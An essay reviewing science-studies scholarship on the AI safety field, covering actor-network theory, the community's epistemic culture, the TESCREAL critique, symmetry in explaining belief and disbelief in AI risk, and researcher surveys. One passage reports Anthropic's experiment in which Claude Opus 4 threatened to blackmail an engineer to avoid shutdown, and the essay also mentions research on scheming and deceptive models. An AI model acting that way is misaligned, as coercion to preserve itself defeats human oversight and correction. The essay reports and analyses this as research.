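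The article's main example is the chatbot. Developers improve chatbots largely by adding data and computing power, so they need people to keep using their products. Chatbots flatter their users, remember earlier conversations and are always available, which encourages people to rely on them and supply more data. The article cites American research from 2026 in which users judged flattering chatbots to be more moral and trustworthy than others. This is useful evidence of influence and has something in common with the passive loss of control that Uuk and colleagues describe. But companies decide how much a chatbot flatters people and what it remembers. The article allows for actors that combine humans and machines, but when it describes chatbots as positioning themselves as "virtual slaves", it leaves out the people who made those decisions.

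The article does not undermine Carlsmith's claim, because it uses his word for something else and refutes none of his six steps. He thinks planning makes the danger distinctive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and may spread, but it isn't trying to spread, while a system that plans could work against the people trying to contain it. The article's definition removes that difference. The article also complains that writers on AI risk imagine supernatural beings, but this criticism fits other writers better than Carlsmith. It quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on a superintelligence that colonises the universe, whereas Carlsmith's argument does not depend on a superintelligence or on a single system taking over the world.

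An opponent could attack the argument itself, as Thorstad (2026) does in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He argues that it depends on a strong version of the claim that agents with very different goals would all seek power, and that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough. Showing that most agents would benefit from more resources does not show that they would take control from humanity to get them. If Thorstad is right, Carlsmith has to find a better defence or lower his estimate, whereas redefining the term doesn't require him to do either.

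### Scallops, door-closers and systems that plan

Actor-network theory makes it hard to dismiss AI risk, as many people do, by saying that a machine cannot want anything. Callon wrote that scallop larvae "refuse" to enter the collectors, and by the same reasoning a language model can refuse too. Some scholars accept this consequence. Puzio, in *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model*, argues for understanding a model's agency through its relations with other things, instead of asking whether it has the right properties by itself. Mitew, in *Eldritch Agency*, studies an AI called Truth Terminal and tries to describe it as neither a tool nor an existential threat.

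*From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* is less consistent. It describes missiles and tanks as agitating for more power, but calls it misleading to credit a chatbot with a motive. Its example is an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to emails suggesting that an engineer was having an affair, and the model threatened to expose him to avoid being shut down. The article objects that the model was only producing words that resembled human writing about blackmail, and that Anthropic had let it choose only between blackmail and accepting its replacement. The objection about how the words were produced resolves little, because a threat can work whatever produced it. The limited choice is a good reason not to assume that models would often resort to blackmail elsewhere.

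Safety researchers can reply that their argument requires goal-directed behaviour, not consciousness. Carlsmith says that a system plans if it uses a model of the world to choose actions that lead to outcomes it rates highly, or does something close enough for people to predict its behaviour on that basis. This excludes thermostats, forest fires and systems that merely write out a plan when asked. It includes AlphaGo, the program that plays Go, but AlphaGo models only the board and so cannot represent power over people. By this standard, the blackmail experiment matters only if the threat was a means to an end, which researchers could investigate by changing the situation and seeing whether the model found another way to avoid replacement.

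Actor-network theory makes it hard to distinguish a device that merely has effects from a system that plans. In a 1988 essay, Latour described an automatic door-closer as doing a porter's work, in much the same language he used for people. A wedge under the door is enough to stop a door-closer permanently, whereas a system that plans might look for a way around the obstacle. A careful fieldworker would notice this difference, and the theory doesn't forbid recording it, but Greimas's definition of an actant gives no special place to planning. Safety researchers have a concept for the difference, though it is not very precise. Carlsmith admits that his ideas about agency are muddy and that this is one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead.

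The sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley raised a more basic objection to non-human agency in *Epistemological Chicken* (1992). They pointed out that Callon knew what the scallops had done because marine biologists had told him. A sociologist has no special skill in observing shellfish, so an account that gives scallops an active part has to rely on the scientists' word. Collins and Yearley thought this reliance gave scientists back the authority that sociologists had spent years learning to question.

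Callon and Latour replied in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bath School!*, a title that refers to the University of Bath, where Collins worked. They said their critics took the division between nature and society for granted, whereas they wanted to explain how people come to draw it. Using the same words for scallops and fishermen avoided assuming this division in advance, and did not imply that scallops have intentions. Callon had already written in 1986 that his vocabulary was no more valid than any other, and that he had to persuade his colleagues it was a good choice.

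The reply justifies the vocabulary but does not explain how a sociologist could check what the biologists reported. This problem is more serious with AI, because much of the evidence about how the most advanced models behave comes from the companies that sell them. A scholar who writes that a model did or did not resist being shut down is usually trusting someone else's experiment. Unlike Callon with his scallops, though, scholars can run many of the experiments themselves, because companies let the public use most of their models. When they cannot, they have to learn how the testers decide what counts as a result.

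## Studies of AI safety researchers as a community

For *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), the Austrian sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina did ethnographic fieldwork among particle physicists and molecular biologists, and found that they did not share one scientific method. The physicists worked in collaborations of hundreds and spent much of their time studying their own detector, because they could not trust its data until they knew what errors it might introduce. The biologists mostly worked alone at a bench. When a procedure failed, they seldom tried to find out why, and varied it until something worked. Knorr Cetina used the term "epistemic culture" for the practices a community of experts shares for producing and checking knowledge.

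Knorr Cetina's account of laboratories draws partly on the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people experience themselves, other people and things as parts of one system. She argued that a laboratory rearranges this system, for example when astronomers study stored images of the sky instead of watching it. Merleau-Ponty was describing human experience in general, but Knorr Cetina used his idea to study what particular experts do with their equipment and colleagues.

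Political scientists use a similar phrase, "epistemic community", which Peter Haas popularised around 1990. He meant a network of professionals who share values and beliefs about cause and effect, and who press governments for the same policies. Haas asked how experts gain influence, while Knorr Cetina asked how they come to know things.

### Four sites

In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) argued that people interested in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) and longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future matter greatly in ethics) had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". They asked how this community develops and maintains itself.

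They begin with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, follows debates on web forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Eventually the student realises that the community that shaped these decisions also influences companies, journalists and governments.

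Ahmed and colleagues examined four sites where, they argue, recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. The first combines web forums with career advice. Newcomers learn about AI safety on forums where established researchers also discuss their work, and those researchers can decide who takes part. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article, people who want to join the AI Alignment Forum must first earn the trust of its members, even if they work on alignment professionally.

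The second site is forecasting. An estimate of when human-level AI will arrive is a claim about technology, but people also use it to choose careers and research topics. The third is research papers, many of which circulate on the forums. The last is prize competitions. The funder chooses the question, so prizes can steer newcomers towards problems the community already considers important.

Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises what Ahmed and colleagues found across these sites. Close networks and shared jargon help the community gain influence, and a fairly small group has a large effect on policy. Its members rely heavily on trust and reputation. Ahmed and colleagues also saw a risk of monoculture, in which everyone reasons from the same assumptions.

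These findings are plausible, but it is hard to tell how much is specific to AI safety. Knorr Cetina compared physicists with biologists, whereas Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe a single community in detail. Many sciences have jargon, rich donors and researchers who trust their friends. Machine learning researchers of all kinds now put papers online before peer review, as noted in Transformer. A comparison with AI ethics, which also has its own conferences and funders, might have shown which habits set safety researchers apart.

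Their question is also closer to Haas's than to Knorr Cetina's, because they ask how people join the community and how its ideas spread more than how a researcher decides that an experiment has worked. A second project by members of the same team, on the working practices of alignment researchers, is closer to Knorr Cetina's subject. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they were colleagues, announced a talk on both projects while the work was still in progress.

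Ahmed has since openly criticized the field. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says that donors pay to place journalists in major newsrooms, and worries that some of them may be "laundering" the ideology of AI safety through the media. The placements are a matter of public record, but supporting the worry would require comparing what these journalists write with what their colleagues write.

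### Seven ideologies and eugenics

The same issue of the journal *First Monday* carried a much harsher account. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, founder of DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, asked why so many people want to build AGI. "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward, in different ways, to technology that surpasses or transforms human beings. Rationalism here means the community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky, which tries to improve how people reason.

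Gebru and Torres trace the values behind AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say that many of the eugenicists' attitudes, including racism and ableism, remain widespread among people building AGI. As a result, they argue, these people produce systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps them avoid accountability. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can develop safety protocols for those.

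The TESCREAL bundle includes people who disagree bitterly about AI. Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, argues that AI's boosters and doomers have common origins. Brennan accepts part of this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan writes that Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both take liberal democracy for granted.

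Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to enhance humans or settle space. Brennan also thinks Torres and longtermists disagree mainly about facts, since anyone who expects AI to threaten extinction within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy.

Another reply, *Against TESCREALISM*, accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by its origin. It argues that the same reasoning would make anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather a eugenicist too. Even Friedrich Nietzsche, who criticized beliefs by tracing their history, warned that the origin of a practice may have little to do with its present purpose.

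The objection defeats any attempt to refute AI risk by pointing to eugenics, but Gebru and Torres also claim that the old attitudes survive and still affect which futures people try to build. That claim could be true even if every forecast of AI catastrophe were correct. Tracing the history of the ideas cannot establish it, though, because movements often abandon the beliefs they grew out of. A shared origin also cannot explain why Yudkowsky and Andreessen want opposite things. Gebru and Torres's advice to stop pursuing AGI is closer to Yudkowsky's position than to that of the companies building it.

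### A test on 69,290 papers

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) tried to test whether AI safety researchers overlook harm to Black people. They started from the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who drew on Foucault to argue that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he were all of humanity. From this they derived three expectations and said beforehand what would count against each. One was that safety papers would rely on evidence about models and seldom on evidence about people. This expectation would fail if safety researchers used data from participants, audits or deployed systems about as often as ethics researchers did.

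One study used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers about safety rose from 0.5 percent to 6.4 percent and overtook the share about ethics. Of the safety papers, 94 percent relied on automated measurements. Harm that affects society directly was mentioned in 11 percent of safety papers, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

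The last figure is less striking given how Silva and Oduro classified the papers. They told the models that ethics covers harms such as discrimination and that safety covers matters such as misalignment and catastrophe, and they allowed each paper only one label. A paper about racial discrimination would almost by definition be labelled ethics. They also used only titles and abstracts, which may omit harms that the papers discuss later. The finding about automated measurements depends less on these choices. Safety researchers could answer it by explaining when tests on models are enough and when they need to study users.

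Their remarks on company policy are even more useful. Leading developers publish frameworks specifying which dangerous capabilities will trigger extra safeguards. Most contain no trigger for discriminatory harm, though Nvidia's covers large-scale unlawful discrimination and Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use. Other companies could add a threshold, or argue that their existing discrimination policies are a better place to address this harm. They could do either without first settling whether their ideas descend from eugenics.

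### What the community said back

When someone posted the abstract and introduction of Ahmed and colleagues' article on LessWrong, the post received three comments, none of which disputed or accepted any of the findings. One reader found the text hard to read and could not find its main point. The person who posted it apologised for the confusion and explained that it was someone else's paper. The third comment was about formatting.

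The short thread is weak evidence that AI safety researchers ignore outsiders. The first reader's complaint was fair, because the introduction describes at length what Ahmed and colleagues studied but includes little about what they found. The thread also doesn't show what people who read the article without commenting thought of it. Gebru and Torres, who accused people of sustaining a racist tradition, drew longer and angrier replies, although Brennan's reply does not discuss their claim about eugenics.

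Two years later, Navaie responded more constructively to Ahmed and colleagues. He notes that they describe how the community works but set no minimum standard for its research, and he proposes a code of eight principles to provide one. They found that people rely on reputation, so he would require researchers to share their materials and let independent teams check important claims. He also suggests that funders set aside 5 to 10 percent of their safety budgets for teams that try to refute prominent results.

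Navaie gives some evidence that following the code would change current practice. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. With so small a sample, the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28 percent, and Navaie classified the papers alone. Nobody has yet shown that following the code improves research, but its principles are specific enough for a laboratory or a journal to adopt or reject.

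### The field's own argument about insularity

Safety researchers were making similar complaints about themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in the field a standard list of questions. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the 17 experts interviewed said the movement's mistakes included insularity, too much abstract reasoning and neglect of policy.

The Transformer article made the charge most fully. It mainly criticized the tight circle of funders, non-profits and companies in which many safety researchers work, live and find partners. Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, had given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. This funder is also Transformer's main source of money, which makes the criticism harder to dismiss as an outsider's hostility.

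Language researchers complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, kept reinventing existing methods. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming" AI with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language, when scientists who hoped for a result saw more in the animals' behaviour than was there. This group took scheming seriously and wanted better evidence for it. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. A common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

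Defenders of publishing without peer review argue that review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. This is a good reason to publish before peer review but not to skip it afterwards, since outsiders can review a paper while its authors work on the next one.

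The community may also be less closed than it was. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a study of the field's history posted on LessWrong, finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as national institutes in Britain, Canada and elsewhere joined a field that previously had one main donor. Government officials may be no better than philanthropists at judging research, but they are less likely to have personal ties to the applicants.

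Some of the debate has moved from research to politics. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after a violent attack that AI safety groups condemned, suggests that the field raised the alarm before building a coalition that could turn the public's fear into political action. Both Transformer articles reach their conclusions without STS, and the one on insularity discusses many of the same issues as Ahmed and colleagues without mentioning them.

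### Whose forecast is it?

Forecasting is a good test of whether descriptions like these can help the people described. In October 2022, eighteen months before Ahmed and colleagues published, a member of the effective altruism community posted *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. The post suggested that people were treating one another's timelines, or estimates of when very capable AI will arrive, as independent evidence, although most of these estimates might come from the same ten or so people.

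Suppose ten experts estimate a date and each is typically wrong by ten years. If their errors are unrelated, the average will typically be wrong by only about three years, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of experts. If nine of them copied the tenth, the average will still typically be wrong by ten years, but the experts will appear to have reached the same answer independently.

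One commenter on the post described a case from about 2018. More than a dozen people had told the commenter that AI would soon reach a certain milestone, and when asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter asked a couple of those people and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Hassabis was right, as AI reached the milestone about a year later, but the others had given the commenter hardly any evidence beyond his word.

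*Deference on AI timelines* reports the results of a later survey. The 91 respondents most often said they relied on their own judgement or on Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Each of these answers was at least twice as common as any other. The next most common answers included Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, whom the survey's organisers grouped with Cotra because their views rested on similar assumptions. The sources were therefore less varied than a list of names would suggest. But the respondents had chosen to take part, and the survey did not measure how much weight they gave to each person.

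As a remedy, the post proposed that anyone who gives a date should also say whose view it relies on. Some people do something like this. In *Broad Timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant gives a 50 percent chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, and adds that deferring to other experts would not lengthen the estimate by much. Readers can then treat the number mostly as that person's own judgement.

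Insiders therefore found both the problem and a remedy without help from STS. Ahmed and colleagues identified forecasting and trust as central to the community. But all experts have to trust one another to some extent, so a forecaster can't tell from that finding alone what to change, and needs to know which estimates people have counted twice.

One reader of the survey results pointed out that people may not like to admit, even to themselves, that they have no view of their own, so the survey may only show whom they claim to defer to. A researcher doing fieldwork could sit in on meetings and see what they actually do. Knorr Cetina spent years watching how physicists learned to distrust their detector. A researcher could similarly follow a forecast from its author to a funder's strategy or a minister's briefing, and see at which points anyone checks it.

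## Methodological symmetry and the question whether AI is dangerous

STS scholars have offered many explanations of why people fear AI, from the economy of attention to the habits of web forums, but have written much less about why others do not. Their field has had a rule against such one-sidedness since 1976, when David Bloor set out the Edinburgh school's "strong programme" in *Knowledge and Social Imagery*.

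### Bloor's four principles

Philosophers had usually explained true beliefs by reason and evidence, and left the mistakes to sociologists. Bloor wanted sociologists to explain scientific beliefs of every kind, and gave them four principles:

- Causality: look for the conditions, social and otherwise, that bring a belief about.
- Impartiality: explain true beliefs as well as false ones, and successes as well as failures.
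- Symmetry: use the same types of cause for both.
- Reflexivity: accept that the same kind of explanation applies to sociology.

A historian might explain Galileo's astronomy by what he saw through his telescope, and his opponents' astronomy by their loyalty to the Church. This is impartial, because both sides get an explanation, but it is not symmetrical. A symmetrical historian would also ask what Galileo hoped to gain from his patrons, and what his opponents saw when they looked through a telescope.

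Symmetry does not imply that true and false beliefs are equally good. Bloor counted experience of the material world among the causes of belief. But people who disagree are often looking at the same thing, so the thing alone cannot explain why they disagree.

Callon and Latour extended the symmetry rule to non-humans. They objected that Bloor explained disputed beliefs about nature by facts about society, as if society were the settled part. Under what Callon called generalised symmetry, a researcher describes scallops and fishermen in the same vocabulary. In a study of AI, the researcher would assume no more about what companies want than about what their models can do. Bloor replied in *Anti-Latour* (1999) that this blurs the difference between a thing and people's beliefs about it. His version of symmetry is more useful for studying the dispute over AI risk because it keeps that difference,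 which is essential to explaining why people with much the same systems in front of them believe such different things.

### Explaining dismissal as well as alarm

A symmetrical study of AI risk would have to look for each possible cause of belief on both sides, beginning with interests. Critics often point out that AI companies profit when their products seem powerful. But when LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that the danger was manageable, he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which let anyone download its models and stood to lose from rules restricting this. Scholars who study the present harms of AI also compete with AI safety researchers for attention and funding.

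There is some evidence about interests on both sides. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers surveyed in the summer of 2024. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that about the same share of researchers in industry as in universities named existential risk as their greatest worry. If alarm were mainly a sales pitch, one might expect more of it in industry. The evidence is only suggestive, since an ordinary employee answering a survey has less to gain from a sales pitch than a chief executive.

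Training is another possible cause. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned. Sceptics may be unconcerned because they haven't done the reading, as safety researchers may be tempted to conclude. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and reading about it may draw someone into a community where worry is normal. A researcher would have to follow the same people over several years to separate these explanations.

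Daily work with AI can also affect what people believe about it. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) traces his scepticism partly to his work as an artist exploring glitches in AI systems. He sees the machine as "fragile, not robust". People who look for failures every day will find plenty, and people who test models for dangerous abilities will find some of those too. Both may be right about what they have seen. Salvaggio is also fairer to his opponents than many critics are, and describes the people he meets at AI risk conferences as well-meaning experts.

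Temperament might also affect whether someone thinks AI is dangerous. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood, and connected his own fears with being "mildly depressed". Hardly anyone has asked what mood underlies the optimists' confidence.

Fisher and Severini come fairly close to a symmetrical study. They compare "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, with "skeptics", who doubt it. They argue that the two camps disagree less about the technology than about three broader questions: whether intelligence needs a biological basis, how far ahead anyone can predict, and what path technological change follows over the long run. They trace transformationalism back to Henry Adams, who saw in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling and inferred a general law of acceleration.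 He predicted that by 2025 or earlier, progress would resemble a straight line to infinity.

Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of argument. This is true of those who think the transformation is inevitable, but less so of the "weak" transformationalists, who think it is only likely. A warning about AI does not even require the claim that the transformation is likely.

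Koçak and colleagues treated the two sides even more impartially. They extracted 1,943 conclusions from Fridman's interviews and found that, within any one topic, optimists and pessimists relied on a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causes and values. Pessimists used slightly more premises per conclusion, perhaps because they felt they had to make a fuller case. But the researchers deliberately don't explain why anyone holds a view, so their study is impartial but not causal.

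### Marres and the controversies over AI

STS has its own tradition of studying both sides of a dispute. Noortje Marres, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, describes controversy analysis as a method for studying the partiality of knowledge (Marres 2015). The method builds on the finding, for which she cites Bloor among others, that people's knowledge claims tend to go together with their political interests. Marres later worked on Shaping AI, a project with teams in Britain, France, Germany and Canada that examined disputes about AI between 2012 and 2022. The project would be a natural place to look for a symmetrical study of the dispute over whether AI is dangerous.

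Shaping AI's British team began in the autumn of 2021 by asking experts from many disciplines which disputes about AI mattered most. *Mapping English-Language AI Research Controversies on Twitter, 2022* calls this a "standpoint methodology". The term comes from feminist theory, where the philosopher Sandra Harding and others argued that research should start from the position of people the usual view leaves out, because they may notice what others miss. In *A tale of two controversies*, Poletti, Marres and colleagues (2026) describe the consultation as a search for important controversies that others might have overlooked. Shaping AI then invited about 35 experts from science, government, industry, activism and the arts to a workshop, where they assessed the "shape" of selected disputes and reshaped them. According to Gobbo, Marres and colleagues in *The Shape-Shifter*, the guiding question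 was how to move from the AI controversies people have to the ones they need.

This work is in one respect closer to symmetry than most STS writing on AI risk, because it studies disputes rather than a single group of believers. But Marres and her colleagues openly judge which controversies society needs, and that is a judgement about what matters. They also do not try to explain why one expert is alarmed and another is not. The period they studied ended before the extinction statement of 2023. HIIG's *Shifting AI Controversies Conference Programme* (2023) lists an evening panel, moderated by Marres, titled "Not my Existential Risk!". The title is little evidence of what the panellists argued, but it suggests that the event was not neutral.

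The project has critics within STS. *Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism* objects that research of this kind accepts people as legitimate participants only if they can put their criticism into words. Many people like or dislike AI without having a worked-out position. A symmetrical study would have to explain their attitudes too, and consulting experts cannot uncover these.

### A review of 81 papers

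Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the case for AI risk in *AI going rogue?*, a review that tries to identify the assumptions academic papers make. They searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, on 27 September 2024 and found 233 records. After removing 45 duplicates, they read the remaining 188 abstracts and kept 110 articles. They excluded 29 of these after a closer reading, which left 81.

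Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers define AI by comparing it with human beings, and treat success at games and benchmarks as progress towards surpassing humans. Many connect the loss of control with machines becoming conscious or sentient. Calculations of dates and probabilities are common. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, investment and data centres that AI depends on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the claims in this literature are bold but often unsubstantiated.

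They give no counts for these findings, so readers cannot tell whether sentience plays a part in fifteen of the papers or fifty. The number matters because a paper that assumes a conscious machine may deserve criticism, but the usual argument about loss of control does not depend on that assumption.

The review moves from describing assumptions to judging them. At the start, Bareis and colleagues say that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, and that they will examine what makes them seem plausible. A symmetrical study could begin this way. By the end, they conclude that AI catastrophe is closer to "wishful worries" than to a plausible future that policymakers must prioritise. The historian David Brock used that phrase for problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones.

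To reach this verdict, they need reasons to think the assumptions are false, and most of the reasons they give come from other people. They mention the long dispute over whether better performance could ever produce consciousness. They also cite Thorstad's argument that computer hardware is improving more slowly than it used to and that research yields less for the same effort. These claims can be answered. The rest of their case is about how the papers are written, such as their dramatic language and the air of precision that numbers give them, but a true warning can also use dramatic language.

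The review is also asymmetrical. Bareis and colleagues attribute the alarm in the papers to rhetoric and to "strategic ignorance" of inconvenient facts, but present the few critics in the sample as "reflective exceptions" who have simply noticed those facts. Their checklist for readers includes whether an author has an interest in drawing attention to AI development, but not whether a critic has an interest in drawing it elsewhere. They suggest that the papers neglect society because computer scientists and engineers wrote most of them. By the same reasoning, the reviewers' background in the social study of technology might help to explain why they find this neglect so serious.

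### What the databases left out

Bareis and colleagues chose the two databases because both list only journals that meet strict standards. They admit that this excludes some scientific views, and suspect that critical voices publish elsewhere. But the AI safety researchers they criticise also publish much of their work elsewhere, in preprints, on forums and on company websites. Carlsmith's six-step argument first circulated this way. The search also required phrases such as "existential risk" or "rogue AI", so it could miss experiments on whether models deceive their trainers.

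The sample therefore probably contains too much philosophy and speculation about the future, and too few experiments. It can show that peer review let a number of weak papers through, which should worry journal editors, but not that the best case for AI risk is weak. The review also appeared sixteen months after the search closed, so the sample contains no evidence from 2025.

Bareis and colleagues recommend that researchers study how AI is embedded in society, including who owns the infrastructure, where the chips come from and how it is all funded. This advice does not depend on their sample or their verdict, because these things determine who gains and who loses from AI and, if catastrophe is a real possibility, help to determine how soon it could happen and who could prevent it. They also want attention to shift away from the worst outcomes. That advice does depend on their verdict, because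 the value of studying AI's supply chain is not a reason to stop preparing for a disaster that could happen.

### When the origin of a belief is evidence

Critics accused Torres of the genetic fallacy, judging a belief by its origin. The mistake is easiest to see when the belief turned out to be right. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but chemists accept the ring because it passed their tests.

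Origins do matter when people have to take a belief on trust. Then it helps to know whether the believer would have believed the same thing anyway. Probability theory makes this exact:

odds of danger after a warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a system is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. An engineer who has examined the system would warn about it 60 percent of the time if it were dangerous and 15 percent of the time if it were not. Her warning multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, and the listener should now put the chance at about 31 percent. If it turns out that her employer pays her to give the warning whatever she finds, the two percentages are equal and the listener should return to 10 percent. The discovery removes a reason to believe the system is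 dangerous but gives no reason to think it safe. The same calculation applies to an engineer who is paid to be reassuring.

A news report from September 2026 shows how hard methodological symmetry can be to apply. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported that the researcher spoke out after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. A critic could say that such talk makes Anthropic's products sound powerful, but it could also frighten customers and legislators, so the researcher's interest is unclear. The resignation is harder to explain by self-interest, since people who resign normally give up a salary.

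Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". Christiano is one of the people others in the field defer to. If some of the famous people who support a warning rely on the same few judgements, their combined support may be weaker evidence than it appears.

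The origins of a claim matter much less once the reasons for it are public. Anyone can check the steps of Carlsmith's argument without knowing who funded him. Interests and training matter most where outsiders cannot check the reasons, as with a company's unpublished tests or a probability based on intuition. In such cases, STS scholars could help AI safety researchers by finding out which warnings and reassurances respond to evidence and which would have been given whatever the evidence.

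### Whether neutrality is possible

STS scholars have never agreed on whether they can or should remain neutral in a dispute. In *Captives of Controversy* (1990), Pam Scott, Evelleen Richards and Brian Martin drew on their own research, including studies of water fluoridation and of vitamin C as a cancer treatment. They argued that a symmetrical analysis nearly always helps the side with less scientific authority, because only that side gains from being treated as an equal. They added that people in the dispute will use the analysis against their opponents, whatever its author intended.

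If they are right, a symmetrical study of AI risk would favour one side, but it is hard to say which. For years most scientists treated talk of AI catastrophe as science fiction, and a symmetrical study would have made such talk more respectable. Since 2023 Nobel laureates and heads of companies have endorsed warnings of catastrophe, and Salvaggio finds that sceptics now apologise for their views in policy meetings. Which side is weaker may also differ between a ministry and a sociology department, so the effect of the study would depend on who read it.

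Harry Collins and Robert Evans drew a different lesson in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They thought their field had shown that scientists have no monopoly on sound judgement, but had not said whose judgement should count instead. They proposed to study expertise as something real that people acquire through experience. People with "contributory" expertise can do the work of a field, while those with "interactional" expertise have spent enough time with its members to discuss the work competently but cannot do it themselves.

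No single group has all the expertise needed to assess AI risk. People who train models know how the models behave, but they are not necessarily experts on how governments respond to emergencies or on the history of technology. Fisher and Severini want a wider idea of expertise for this reason. To contribute, sociologists would have to learn enough about current systems to discuss them with the people who build them. Collins had studied AI for decades before he wrote *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), in which he argued that people deferring to stupid machines was a greater danger than clever machines taking over. This is a first-order assessment that others can check against what machines have done since.

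In *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (2004), Latour worried that people were using arguments similar to his own to avoid action on a real danger. He had spent years showing how much work it takes to make a fact certain, and an American political strategist had advised Republicans to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty about global warming. Latour also accused critics of a double standard. They treat the things other people believe in as mere projections and explain those people's behaviour by hidden forces, but remain realists about whatever they hold dear. He wanted scholars to get closer to facts by studying everything that sustains those facts.

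AI sceptics differ from those Republicans, because climate scientists largely agreed about warming in 2004, while experts on AI disagree about the risk of extinction. Latour's complaint about the double standard is more relevant. It applies quite well to Bareis and colleagues, who treat belief in AI catastrophe as an effect of rhetoric but corporate power as a plain fact.

### What AI researchers believe

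The extinction statement made AI experts look more united than they were. Fisher and Severini point out that Guterres presented it as the view of "scientists and experts" in general, although experts disagreed about whether human-level AI would be good and whether it would transform society at all. Sceptics go further and suggest that most researchers are not worried. Two large surveys appear to support opposite conclusions.

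*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) summarises a 2023 survey that asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Among the 1,321 who answered this version of the question, the median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very large numbers. O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3 percent named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use and 9 percent misinformation. They present this as a corrective to AI safety researchers' focus on speculative risks.

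The results are compatible, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, which is alarmingly high for such an event, and still worry most about criminals using AI next year. The 3 percent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" (4 percent) and "disempowerment" (1 percent) were separate categories. Together the three would make up as much as 8 percent, close to the share for misinformation, although merging malicious use with other misuse would bring that group to about 20 percent.

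O'Donovan and colleagues object that the organisation behind the 2023 survey concentrates on existential risk, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain people are. Both points are fair. But O'Donovan and colleagues belong to an STS department, want policymakers to concentrate on present concerns, and chose a question on which a remote danger was unlikely to come first. Symmetry requires readers to be equally wary of both teams. Only about 5 percent of those O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed their survey, which closed in July 2024.

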